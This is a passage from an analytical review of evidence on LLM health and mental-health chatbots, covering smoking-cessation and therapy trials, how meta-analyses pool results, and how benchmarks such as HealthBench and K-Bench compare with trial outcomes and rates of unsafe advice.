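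A 2019 study, *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement*, shows how missing answers can create an apparent effect on smoking. It covered 57,214 users of an app called Smoke Free, some of whom were offered a chatbot that was not an LLM. After a month, only 6,111 answered a survey. Researchers in this field often count everyone who doesn't answer as a smoker. By that method, 15.8% of people offered the chatbot had quit, compared with 7.1% of the others, and the odds of quitting were 2.44 times as high. Among people who answered, the rates were 79.5% and 73.3%, and the odds were only 1.41 times as high.

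Judging by the published figures, about 20% of the chatbot group answered the survey, compared with 10% of the others. The first method counts missing people as smokers, which favours whichever group answers more often, although it is usually considered cautious. Much of the apparent benefit under that method therefore arose because the chatbot group was twice as likely to reply. The second method is also flawed, because people who have quit are probably keener to report it.

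Chatbots that use an LLM throughout are at an earlier stage of testing. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) describes adding one to an existing text messaging programme for 23 smokers to see whether people would use and accept it. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) also reports a feasibility study. Neither study was designed to show whether a chatbot helps people quit.

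The University of Hong Kong has started a trial of an LLM chatbot that supports smokers for 12 weeks (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Real-time Smoking Cessation Instant Messaging Support*). According to Syfrah, the primary outcome is abstinence at six months, confirmed by both a breath test and a saliva test. The researchers expected to finish collecting these data by the end of June 2026, but no results have been found. *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population*, a trial of an earlier chatbot in 34 Madrid health centres, also used chemical tests at six months, so this standard is practical outside a laboratory.

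The Hong Kong team's next trial will compare an LLM chatbot with human support. Tundra Space's *Building Capacity and Promoting Smoking Cessation in the Community* lists a planned enrolment of 998 smokers and a control group that receives human-led instant messaging. If the two groups are equal in size and about 10% of each quit, the trial could measure the difference in quit rates to within about 4 percentage points. A chatbot that helped 7% of smokers to quit could then be judged as effective as human support that helped 10%, unless the researchers set a strict non-inferiority margin in advance.

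## What the trials show when set side by side

The table lists the main randomised trials in which an LLM wrote, or probably wrote, at least some of the replies. It leaves out most pilots. It also leaves out the trials of Wysa and QuitBot, because people had written those chatbots' replies in advance. Where a trial had several primary outcomes or did not make clear which was the main one, the table gives the outcome that is easiest to compare.

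| Chatbot | Participants | Length | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with symptoms | 4 weeks | Waiting list | Depression (PHQ-9) | 3.5 points lower |
| Kai | 995 students | 12 weeks | Waiting list; group therapy | Anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.2 points lower than either |
| ChatMind | 147 adults | 3 weeks | No chatbot; ChatGPT | Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points lower than no chatbot; no clear difference from ChatGPT |
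| Limbic Care | 540 adults with symptoms | 6 weeks | Digital workbook | Use; depression (PHQ-9) | Opened 2.4 times as often; same fall in depression |
| Flourish | 486 students | 6 weeks | Waiting list | Positive mood (0 to 36) | 1.7 points higher |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 women | 6 months | No access | Depression (PHQ-8) | 1.5 points lower |
| Rosie | 400 mothers and pregnant women | 12 months | Monthly children's book | Depression (PHQ-9) | No clear difference |
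| GPT-4o, personal advice | 2,302 adults | 20 minutes | Chat about hobbies | Wellbeing 2 to 3 weeks later | No clear difference |
| ChatGPT | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other voices and topics | Loneliness, dependence | No clear difference |
| Llama 3.1, warm versions | 2,028 adults | 4 weeks | Cold versions | Emotional health | No clear difference |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | 1,298 adults | One session | Usual sources | Right level of care | At most 44%, against 43% |
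| ChatGPT, symptom advice | 600 adults | 4 minutes | Ada symptom checker | Right level of care | 10 percentage points lower |
| GPT-4o, HPV vaccine | 1,297 parents | 3 minutes or more | No message; official information | Intention after 45 days | No clear difference from either |
| GPT-4, HPV vaccine | 2,671 parents | 2 weeks | Usual care | Vaccinated or booked | 7.1%, against 1.8% |
| Bloom | 54 adults | 4 weeks | Same app without an LLM | Daily steps | No clear difference |

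Chatbots mostly did better than a waiting list or usual care, and no better than the other help that researchers offered. The main exception is Kai, whose users were less anxious than students in group therapy, although that therapy did no better for anxiety than the waiting list.

### How pooling works

A pooled analysis, or meta-analysis, converts the result of each trial into an effect size and takes a weighted average. Precise trials count for more. If every trial were estimating the same effect, the weight of each would depend only on its standard error (SE):

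weight = 1 ÷ SE²

But a chatbot for depressed students and one for people awaiting surgery probably have different true effects. Researchers therefore usually add the variance between studies, written τ² (tau squared):

weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

Including τ² changes the average a great deal when the trials differ widely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, estimated τ² at 0.33. The largest trial they included, of Limbic Care, had 540 participants, and the smallest, of ChatGPT for people about to have knee surgery, had 55. If trials were weighted by precision alone, the Limbic trial would count about ten times as much as the knee surgery trial. With τ² included, it counts about 1.2 times as much.

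Heterogeneity is variation between trthe results of trials beyond what chance would produce. The *I*² statistic estimates the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between trials. A prediction interval is more useful to someone choosing a chatbot, because it estimates where the true effect would fall in a new but similar trial, while a confidence interval describes only the average effect.

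A single trial can account for much of the heterogeneity. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an *I*² of 87%. Removing one early trial of Woebot, the scripted therapy app, lowered it to 60%.

### Three pooled analyses

Zhang and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2025 and pooled 14 randomised trials of chatbots that generated at least some of their replies. The trials had to measure a problem such as depression, anxiety or stress. The comparison group could not have a chatbot, which rules out comparisons such as ChatMind against ChatGPT.

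Du and colleagues compared LLM chatbots with rule-based ones in 15 studies published between January 2020 and July 2025. They accepted non-randomised studies, which made up two of the 15.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November 2026, covered chatbots with CBT as a core component, whether or not they generated text. It included only randomised trials in adults and excluded pilots. It found ten trials with 1,301 participants. Eight of these trials, with 1,161 participants, also measured anxiety.

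The table shows the pooled effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers mean fewer symptoms in the chatbot group, so the CBT review's published figures of −0.40 and −0.03 appear here without the minus sign.

| | Depression | Anxiety | Chatbots that used an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) | 9 or 10 of 14 |
| Du and colleagues, LLM | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) | 6 of 6 |
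| Du and colleagues, rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | None, by their definition |
| CBT review | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | At most 2 of 10 |

Across all outcomes, Zhang and colleagues found an average effect of 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. The prediction interval ran from −0.85 to 1.67, so the next trial could find anything from a large disadvantage to a very large benefit. If true effects follow a bell curve around 0.30 with a variance of 0.33 (a standard deviation of 0.58), the chatbot would do worse than the comparison in about 30% of settings. That would not necessarily mean the chatbot harmed people, because some comparison groups also received help.

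The paper reports 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes it lists for the 14 trials add up to 2,375. The larger figure probably counts the same people again for each outcome.

Pooled estimates for chatbots of all kinds have been fairly stable. A 2024 analysis of 18 trials, described in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, found effects of 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, later covered trials up to October 2025 that compared a chatbot with any control. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), it found 39 trials, with average effects of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety.

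### How many of the pooled trials tested an LLM

These averages are weaker evidence about LLM therapy chatbots than the papers' titles suggest. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' descriptions, nine of their 14 trials tested an LLM. A tenth tested Emohaa, which combined a generative component with a more rigid one. The others included a 2022 version of the companion app Replika that ran on an older kind of neural network, and Elomia, which used a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it.

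Several of the nine LLM trials had little to do with therapy. Two tested chatbots that explained an operation or anaesthetic to patients, and two used chatbots to help students practise speaking English. Information or practice may ease anxiety about an operation or a language class, but that is poor evidence that a chatbot can treat an anxiety disorder. Only the Therabot and Limbic Care trials appear in both this analysis and the table of main trials.

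The evidence for the LLM group in the analysis by Du and colleagues is weaker still. The group includes both of the analysis's non-randomised studies, one of which had 12 older adults. Of its four randomised trials, one tested Therabot, one compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline, and two tested chatbots that prepared patients for surgery. The estimate for depression comes from only three studies, which is why its interval is so wide. The difference between LLM and rule-based chatbots was 0.10 for depression, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.75, so the analysis can't establish which kind works better.

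The two reviews also classify some chatbots differently. Zhang and colleagues count Emohaa and another Chinese chatbot, XiaoE, as wholly or partly generative, whereas Du and colleagues evidently count both as rule-based. These two are also the only generative chatbots in the CBT review. That review's ten trials include none from the table of main trials, although its researchers repeated their search in August 2026. Its estimate of 0.40 therefore comes mostly from trials of scripted chatbots.

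### Which features go with larger effects

The main trials allow a rougher but more relevant comparison. The table below lists those that measured depression, from largest effect to smallest.

| Chatbot | Effect size | Compared with | Depression at the start | Length | Tie to the chatbot's maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 0.58 | Waiting list | PHQ-9 of about 15.5 | 4 weeks | Researchers built it |
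| ChatMind | 0.47 | No chatbot | No symptoms required | 3 weeks | Recruited partly through a sister app |
| Kai | 0.39 | Waiting list | PHQ-9 of 7.9 | 12 weeks | Lead researcher works for the company |
| Mindsurf | About 0.3 | No access | Mostly moderate or worse | 6 months | None declared |
| Kai | 0.13 | Group therapy | PHQ-9 of 7.9 | 12 weeks | Lead researcher works for the company |
| Rosie | 0.05 | Children's books | Half scored 3 or lower | 12 months | Researchers built it |
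| Limbic Care | 0.00 | Digital workbook | Symptoms required | 6 weeks | Company ran the trial |
| Flourish | Not significant | Waiting list | No symptoms required | 6 weeks | Two researchers work for the company |

The size of the effect is most clearly linked to what the chatbot was compared with. All the effects of 0.3 or more come from comparisons with a waiting list or no chatbot. Because trials differ in many other ways, the best evidence comes from those with two comparison groups, where the chatbot and its users stay the same. Kai's advantage on depression over group therapy was about a third of its advantage over the waiting list, and Kuta and colleagues found that ChatMind's almost disappeared when it was compared with ChatGPT.

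The pooled analyses do not clearly show larger effects against passive controls than against active ones. Zhang and colleagues found effects about 0.20 larger against passive controls, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.45). They counted routine care as an active control, along with self-help books and education. The CBT review found the reverse for depression, with an effect of 0.53 against books and 0.19 against waiting lists.

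The type of comparison group probably didn't cause that reversal. Only three trials in the review used a waiting list, and one of them, from Malawi, supplied 487 of the 814 participants and found almost no benefit. The subgroup results also seem to use a different weighting from the main result. The effect was 0.25 for retrieval-based chatbots, which select prepared replies, and 0.27 for generative ones. If the weighting were the same, these would average to the main result of 0.40, which is impossible because both are lower.

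There is some evidence that people with more symptoms benefit more. The largest effect came from Therabot, whose users started with the most severe depression, and chatbots had little effect on the depression scores of healthy students and new mothers. But ChatMind is an exception, and in the Mindsurf trial women with moderate distress improved more than those with severe distress. The CBT review found slightly larger effects in clinical groups than in people with milder symptoms (0.34 against 0.23), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

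Only the ChatMind trial directly compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with a general one as people normally use it, and it was too small to show which works better. In a related comparison, Zhang and colleagues report an average effect of 0.77 for "social-oriented" chatbots, which offer company and emotional support, and 0.01 for "task-oriented" ones, which give information or guide exercises. They suggest that developers should build in empathy and warmth.

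This recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the two kinds of chatbot also differed in their users, aims and outcomes. The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trial randomly assigned participants to different levels of warmth from the same model, and found that warmth had no effect on emotional health after four weeks. A warm manner may matter more in a chatbot that also delivers therapy, but no large trial has tested that.

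Longer treatment has no clear advantage either. Nearly all of Therabot's lead over the control group appeared in the first four weeks, and Mindsurf's effect was about the same after one month as after six. The CBT review's largest effect, 0.95, was for treatment lasting more than eight weeks, but that comes from one trial with 63 people. Du and colleagues found that rule-based chatbots did better over four to eight weeks than over shorter periods, but the number of days made no significant difference when they analysed it directly.

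Too few trials are independent of a chatbot's makers to show how much developer involvement affects the results. The researchers who tested Mindsurf declared no ties to its maker, and their result falls in the middle of the table. Developers have published disappointing results, including those for Rosie and Limbic Care. None of the three pooled analyses tested whether developers' own trials found larger effects than independent ones.

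### Where the 16% figure comes from

A 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* found that only 16% of studies of LLM chatbots properly tested whether they work. As SmarterArticles points out, the figure counts studies, but articles about AI therapy often report it as a share of chatbots. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to "LLM-based chatbot interventions".

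That review, by Hua, Siddals, Ma and colleagues, sorted 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 into three levels: bench tests of whether a system works technically, pilots of whether people will use it, and clinical efficacy tests of whether symptoms fall. Of the studies of LLM chatbots, 16% tested clinical efficacy and 77% were still in early validation. Across chatbots of all types, 47% of studies tested efficacy.

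The share of studies that test efficacy can differ greatly from the share of chatbots that have been through a trial. If researchers publish nine technical studies of a chatbot and then a trial of it, only 10% of the studies test efficacy, even though the chatbot has been tested. The share of studies also doesn't show how many found a benefit, since a study that finds none still counts as an efficacy test.

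SmarterArticles argues that the true share for the products people use must be even lower, because the review covered academic studies and many commercial apps have none. That is probably right if we count apps, but it is less clear if we count users, because most of them choose a few general-purpose assistants. Several trials have tested ChatGPT, though in older versions and not always for mental health.

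The 16% share is also low partly because of timing. LLM chatbots accounted for 45% of new studies in 2024, and a laboratory test takes much less time than recruiting and following hundreds of people. Every trial in the table of main trials was published in final form after the period the review covered, so the 16% no longer describes the field accurately.

The preprint by Suhas and colleagues cites a different review in which 16% of studies checked a model's replies for potentially harmful content. The two 16% figures are easy to confuse.

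### Weaknesses the trials share

In most of the therapy and wellbeing trials, participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 14 trials they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, and rated five as high risk. SmarterArticles reports that Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of 39 trials as high risk, mainly because participants can't be blinded to a conversation.

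A high-risk rating means a result could be biased, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. The CBT review cites evidence from psychotherapy trials that self-report does not necessarily exaggerate benefits. But the bias is likely to be greatest when one group gets a new app and the other gets nothing, and chatbots have done best in trials of that kind.

Attrition ranged from seven of 210 people in the Therabot trial to more than a third in the ChatMind trial. Some of the pooled trials lost far more people from one group than from the other. In the trial that compared a chatbot with a nurse hotline, the dropout rates differed by 34 percentage points, according to Zhang and colleagues, and in the XiaoE trial they differed by 24.

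Du and colleagues rated most of the randomised trials they reviewed as low risk for missing data, partly because a statistical test had found the losses to be random. Such a test can only detect patterns in the answers researchers have, so it could miss that people left because they had felt worse since their last questionnaire.

Few trials followed people after treatment ended, so it is unclear how long the benefits of chatbots last. Suhas and colleagues say that the short-term benefits do not persist, citing the 2024 analysis of 18 trials, which found no substantial effect at three months. This is weak evidence because only two of the 18 trials had a three-month follow-up, which gave the analysis little chance of detecting a lasting benefit. Kai users were still doing better than people on the waiting list three months after the programme, although a third of each group had stopped answering.

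The trials are even less informative about harm. Most excluded people at risk of suicide, and several had staff or software checking the conversations. They were also too small to detect rare events. When researchers see no serious events among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. None of the 336 students assigned to Kai had a serious adverse event, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.9%, or 9,000 people in a service with a million similar users.

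Other research on harms does not fill this gap. According to a review cited by Suhas and colleagues, only 18% of studies in which people used a chatbot had a procedure for detecting immediate risks such as self-harm. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, which covers chatbots for cancer patients, found that studies more often reported whether people liked a chatbot than whether it was safe. SmarterArticles describes a review from August 2026 that listed 22 types of harm from 119 papers. According to that review, nobody knows how often problems such as false statements and flattery occur or how they affect users.

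Models also change faster than researchers can publish trials. At least five of the main trials used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced, and Rosie probably changed while its trial was running. A newer model might give better support or be more persuasive when it is wrong, and researchers cannot tell which from the older results. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, all but one of which used a privately owned model without giving enough detail to identify the version. Other researchers cannot repeat such a study, or tell whether a different result comes from the participants or from a change in the model.

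## Where trials and benchmarks disagree

By the time researchers publish a trial, newer models have usually replaced the one they tested, so anyone judging a current chatbot has to rely largely on benchmarks and expert ratings. On these measures, LLMs appear knowledgeable about medicine and fairly skilled at therapy, but estimates of how often their advice is dangerous conflict. In trials, however, the models' medical knowledge has not reliably led users to make better decisions, and no known study has shown that chatbots with higher scores for therapeutic skill relieve symptoms better.

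### Medical knowledge

The earliest evidence that LLMs know medicine came from exam questions, which look very different from what patients type. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a US licensing exam. The question describes a 46-year-old woman with double vision, eye pain and weight loss, gives her pulse, blood pressure and examination findings, and offers a choice of causes. The paper's examples from patients include "How do you fix numbness?"

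Exam results also depend heavily on the test. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care*, a report by an expert group, cites one study in which GPT-4 answered 84% of psychiatric exam questions correctly. In another study it cites, reviewers judged GPT-4 correct on 31% of 94 prompts written in the style of the licensing exam, though the groups of reviewers often disagreed.

OpenAI's benchmark HealthBench comes closer to ordinary use, because the model replies in free text to a realistic conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each conversation has a list of criteria, each worth a positive or negative number of points. GPT-4.1 checks the reply against each criterion in turn. The score is the points earned divided by the points available.

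*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied these criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries Google displays with its search results. The typical summary had 12 criteria. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and 30% described something the reply should avoid.

An invented list for a parent who asks how to treat a baby's fever might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
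|---|---|
| Asks how old the baby is | +5 |
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs emergency care | +10 |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | +5 |
| Recommends aspirin | −10 |

A reply that met only the first two criteria would earn 15 of the 20 available points, or 75%. If it also recommended aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, its score would fall to 25%. But if it recommended giving a newborn plenty of water, which can be fatal, the score would stay at 75% because no criterion covers that mistake. Draelos and colleagues criticise HealthBench for missing unlisted mistakes, since there are endless ways to give bad medical advice. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that people set the points by hand without explaining why one element counts for more than another.

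HealthBench also ends with the model's reply, so it doesn't measure what the user does next. A model can earn points for asking the baby's age, but the test can't show whether the parent answers, or reads as far as the advice about emergency care and follows it. In the Oxford trial, models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in at most 34.5%.

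For triage, the benchmarks and trials agree better than the average scores suggest. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies. LLMs chose the right level of care in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and people without medical training did so in 47.3% to 62.4%. The LLMs' advantage came entirely from cases that needed an ordinary appointment, so their higher average scores don't imply that an LLM's advice would help people in other cases.

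| Percentage correct | LLMs | People without medical training |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| Non-urgent cases that need a doctor | 94.1 | 70.8 |
| Cases suitable for care at home | 10.8 | 35.6 |

The German trial of ChatGPT's advice used about 2 emergencies, 14 cases for a doctor's appointment and 11 for care at home. With that mix, the figures in the table imply the following averages:

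LLMs: (2 × 66.7 + 14 × 94.1 + 11 × 10.8) ÷ 27 = 58%

People: (2 × 67.9 + 14 × 70.8 + 11 × 35.6) ÷ 27 = 56%

An adviser only two percentage points more accurate than the people it advises can't help them much, and in the trial participants' accuracy hardly changed. The calculation is rough because the percentages come from a few studies with different cases. Still, the results for each level of care gave reason to expect little overall benefit, and to expect ChatGPT to do worst on minor complaints, as it did.

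### Facts that patients leave out

None of the LLM studies in that review let patients enter their own symptoms. A researcher who writes a case has already decided which facts matter, which a patient may not know. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) named this problem the preformulation gap and pointed out that doctors close it by taking a history. It cited a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors using only the referral letter and the history reached the final diagnosis for 66.

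The paper's own test used four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes, has skipped an insulin injection and is breathing strangely. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that needs urgent treatment.

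The researchers sent the messages to three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models responded to the vomiting with home-care advice for food poisoning or dehydration, and with no questions about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. All three identified the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so they could apply the knowledge that an exam tests when given the relevant fact, but none of their earlier replies had requested it.

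A short instruction to ask the most important questions first eliminated the early self-care advice in all 12 conversations. But the patient's messages followed a fixed script, so the important facts came out whatever the model asked. The researchers repeated two of the cases with an LLM playing a patient who answered only what the model asked. The instruction made the models ask questions earlier, but not necessarily the right ones. The diabetes came up before the patient mentioned skipping insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction, and in none of the three with it.

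The patient's choice of words also mattered. All three models began with emergency warnings when the patient wrote "chest hurt", but responded less urgently to a sore calf that turned out to be a possible sign of a blood clot. When a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to "drink and sleep", one model interpreted "drink" as drinking water and encouraged small sips. The paper also cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice often changed when friends or family played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care.

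These 12 conversations can't show how often chatbots miss something important, because the researchers chose the cases to illustrate the problem, ran each one once per model and condition, and scored the transcripts themselves. The models' final advice was usually cautious, with or without the instruction. But the test suggests that a benchmark could predict real use better if it started from the patient's first message and made the model find the facts itself.

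### Answers that doctors rate as unsafe

Estimates of how often chatbots give dangerous advice vary widely. In a journal study published in February 2026, Draelos and colleagues had doctors judge chatbots' answers to 222 questions that patients might ask. The doctors rated 5.0% of Claude's answers unsafe, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, the researchers judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful, which is 150 times lower than the doctors' rate for a model with the same name.

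Much of this gap comes from what the researchers counted. Each participant in the advice trial had a 20-minute conversation containing many messages, most of them harmless, whereas Draelos and colleagues collected one complete answer per question. Without the trial's safety filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have received at least one potentially harmful message. Counting people instead of messages reduces the gap from 150-fold to 14-fold.

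The questions also differed. Draelos and colleagues used only questions about diagnosis or treatment, because these seemed the most dangerous to answer badly. About two-thirds concerned children or women's health, including newborns, pregnancy and breastfeeding, where ordinary advice can be harmful. Participants in the advice trial talked about health, careers, relationships or hobbies, and poor career advice is much less likely to injure someone than poor medical advice.

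The doctors also read every answer, while the trial's researchers reviewed only messages that the filter flagged. Participants never saw those messages, so the trial can't show whether people would have followed the worst advice.

Draelos and colleagues sent each question once, with no follow-up. When they asked what to do about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested extra fluids for a baby, including water. A doctor objected because babies under six months should not have water. In a longer conversation, the parent might have mentioned that the child was four, or GPT-4o might have asked the child's age. Failing to ask for such information was the most common fault across all four chatbots.

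The doctors called an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm someone who acted on it. This standard is sensible for finding faults, but it doesn't measure how many people come to harm. Only one doctor judged the answers to each question, and experts in the advice trial often disagreed about which messages were harmful, so another doctor might have found a noticeably different rate of unsafe answers.

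Draelos and colleagues estimate that if even 5% of chatbot answers were unsafe, Americans would receive more than two million unsafe answers a month, because 43 million of them ask a chatbot a medical question at least once a month. The estimate assumes that the study's 222 questions are typical of what people ask, but the researchers deliberately left out questions that only sought information. They also suggest that doctors give unsafe answers much less than 5% of the time, but they did not test any doctors.

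The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the rates themselves, because every model answered the same questions and the doctors did not know which chatbot wrote each answer. Claude gave 11 unsafe answers and GPT-4o gave 30, a difference too large to be explained by chance. All four models have since been replaced, so the ranking is out of date, but the method would work equally well on current models.

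### Skill as a therapist

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots handle conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse. It ran 125 combinations of model, instructions and settings through the same 200 simulated cases, 40 of which involved no such risk. GPT-4o played the patients and judged the transcripts.

Most models did very well, with overall scores ranging from 81 to 99 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 at the top. Scores varied much more on risk exploration, which covers whether a chatbot asks enough to find out how much danger someone is in. The average there was 80 and the lowest score was 22. Supportive language is evidently easier for LLMs than asking the right questions. Draelos and colleagues found the same weakness in medical answers.

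The GPT-4o judge matched the clinicians' agreed answers on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than individual clinicians, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Suppose that each clinician gave the agreed answer to a yes-or-no item 94.4% of the time and made mistakes independently. Two clinicians would give the same answer whenever both were right or both were wrong:

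0.944² + 0.056² = 0.894

This is how much they actually agreed. The judge was therefore probably about as consistent as a typical clinician, which is still good enough to make large-scale testing practical.

It is less certain that the simulated patients behaved like real ones. The researchers found that the simulated patients' language resembled the language in 50 real conversations with another chatbot, but none of those conversations involved people at risk. The comparison therefore did not cover the cases that K-Bench was mainly designed to test.

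*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) found that results can depend heavily on who plays the patient. It tested an interviewing model on 60 scenarios with both simulated patients and clinicians acting as patients. The model typically sent 16 messages to a simulated patient and 60 to a clinician, although only the simulations had a length limit. An AI judge scored both sets of conversations, and the correlation between the scores was 0.43, where 1 would mean that both sets ranked the scenarios in exactly the same order. The correlation was 0.68 for the same model before its special training.

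Changing the judging model also changes the scores. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, gave identical answers to older and newer judging models, and the newer ones scored them lower, especially for empathy and listening. Rankings were more stable, and three mental health benchmarks mostly agreed on which models were best and worst. Comparing models within one benchmark is therefore safer than comparing a score from this year with one from 2024.

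Other researchers have used the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which was made for human therapists. It covers general skills, such as warmth, and CBT techniques, such as helping a client examine a belief. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener of Aarhus University and colleagues gave 65 mildly or moderately distressed students one 30-minute session with a CBT chatbot. Trained graduate students then rated the transcripts.

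*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 out of 66 points, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The difference was statistically significant across all the human studies (*d* = −0.30), but not when the researchers used only the six best ones (*d* = −0.08). The chatbot was better than the therapists at expressing empathy and worse at adapting techniques to the individual.

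The comparison is indirect because the human therapists saw different clients, and the chatbot's raters knew they were judging an AI. The choice of raters can strongly affect such results. In *A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy*, people with experience of therapy recognised the AI's sessions and disliked them, while less experienced raters could not reliably tell which were which. In a study described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 professionals and trainees rated a human therapist above ChatGPT, but they compared only one transcript from each. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* (Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer, 2026), 12 experienced supervisors who were not told that the therapist was an AI judged its session moderately competent.

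### Whether ratings predict improvement

The most favourable ratings come from Limbic, the company behind the Limbic Care app. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs guided by Limbic's additional software scored higher than licensed therapists on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Clinicians rated the sessions without knowing who had conducted them. According to the company, 74% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of the human ones.

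Limbic also compared recovery rates among nearly 9,000 people who had used its products. It reports that 51.7% of those with the highest exposure to the software recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less exposure. This is the closest evidence so far that a highly rated system also produces better outcomes, but Limbic did not assign exposure at random, so the comparison doesn't establish that the system caused the higher recovery rate.

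The randomised trial of Limbic Care is a better guide. Depression scores fell as far with the workbook as with the app, although the workbook could not converse and so could not have been rated for warmth or guiding a discussion. It is unclear whether the app used the same software version as the rated sessions. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a high score on a therapist's scale means greater relief from symptoms.

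Similarly, in the trial of warmer and colder versions of Llama, users who felt better understood did not become emotionally healthier, although those chatbots were not delivering therapy.

The evidence does not rule out a link between a chatbot's skill and its users' improvement. A benchmark might identify harmful chatbots but fail to separate acceptable ones from excellent ones, especially if most current models score near the top. Vowels and colleagues say they did not measure changes in symptoms or whether people sought help. Herbener told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy is "not the same as clinical effectiveness".

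Comparing existing trials won't settle whether benchmark scores predict trial results. The main trials of therapy and wellbeing have tested only about eight chatbots, and with eight data points a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The trials also used different comparison groups and kinds of participant, which would obscure any link.

Researchers could instead randomly assign people to versions of one chatbot with clearly different benchmark scores and measure their symptoms after eight weeks. Detecting a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people in each group, which a company with millions of users could easily recruit. If the higher-scoring version repeatedly produced better results, developers would have good reason to use the benchmark in place of some trials.

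### What benchmarks can do that trials can't

To show that a serious event happens to fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 people without seeing one. Most therapy trials also exclude the people at highest risk. A benchmark can test a chatbot on hundreds of simulated crises without endangering anyone. K-Bench has 160 cases that involve risk, some with several problems at once.

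Benchmarks are also fast enough to keep up with new models. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases and collected 35,055 answers. They wrote each case as if it came from a clinician, a relative or the person affected, and found that many models gave lay users simpler and more hedged advice than they gave clinicians. They did not define correct answers because experts often disagree about treatment. A trial would need thousands of participants to compare so many models, and several of the models would be obsolete before it ended.

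Benchmarks are also fast enough for developers to check whether a change that sounds helpful makes any difference. Vowels and colleagues compared ordinary instructions with therapeutic ones in 61 matched pairs. The therapeutic instructions raised the score for handling risk in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37, with an average gain of only 0.11 points. One weak model improved by almost 18 points, but the best models changed little. These results fit the trial comparing ChatMind with ChatGPT, which found no clear difference, although that trial was small.

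A poor benchmark result is often more informative than a good one. In the study by Draelos and colleagues, GPT-4o suggested shaking a child's head to remove playdough from an ear, a fault that needs fixing whatever a trial might find. But a model that avoids every mistake the benchmark lists could still fail with a frightened parent who leaves out the child's age.

### Whether to require trials before release

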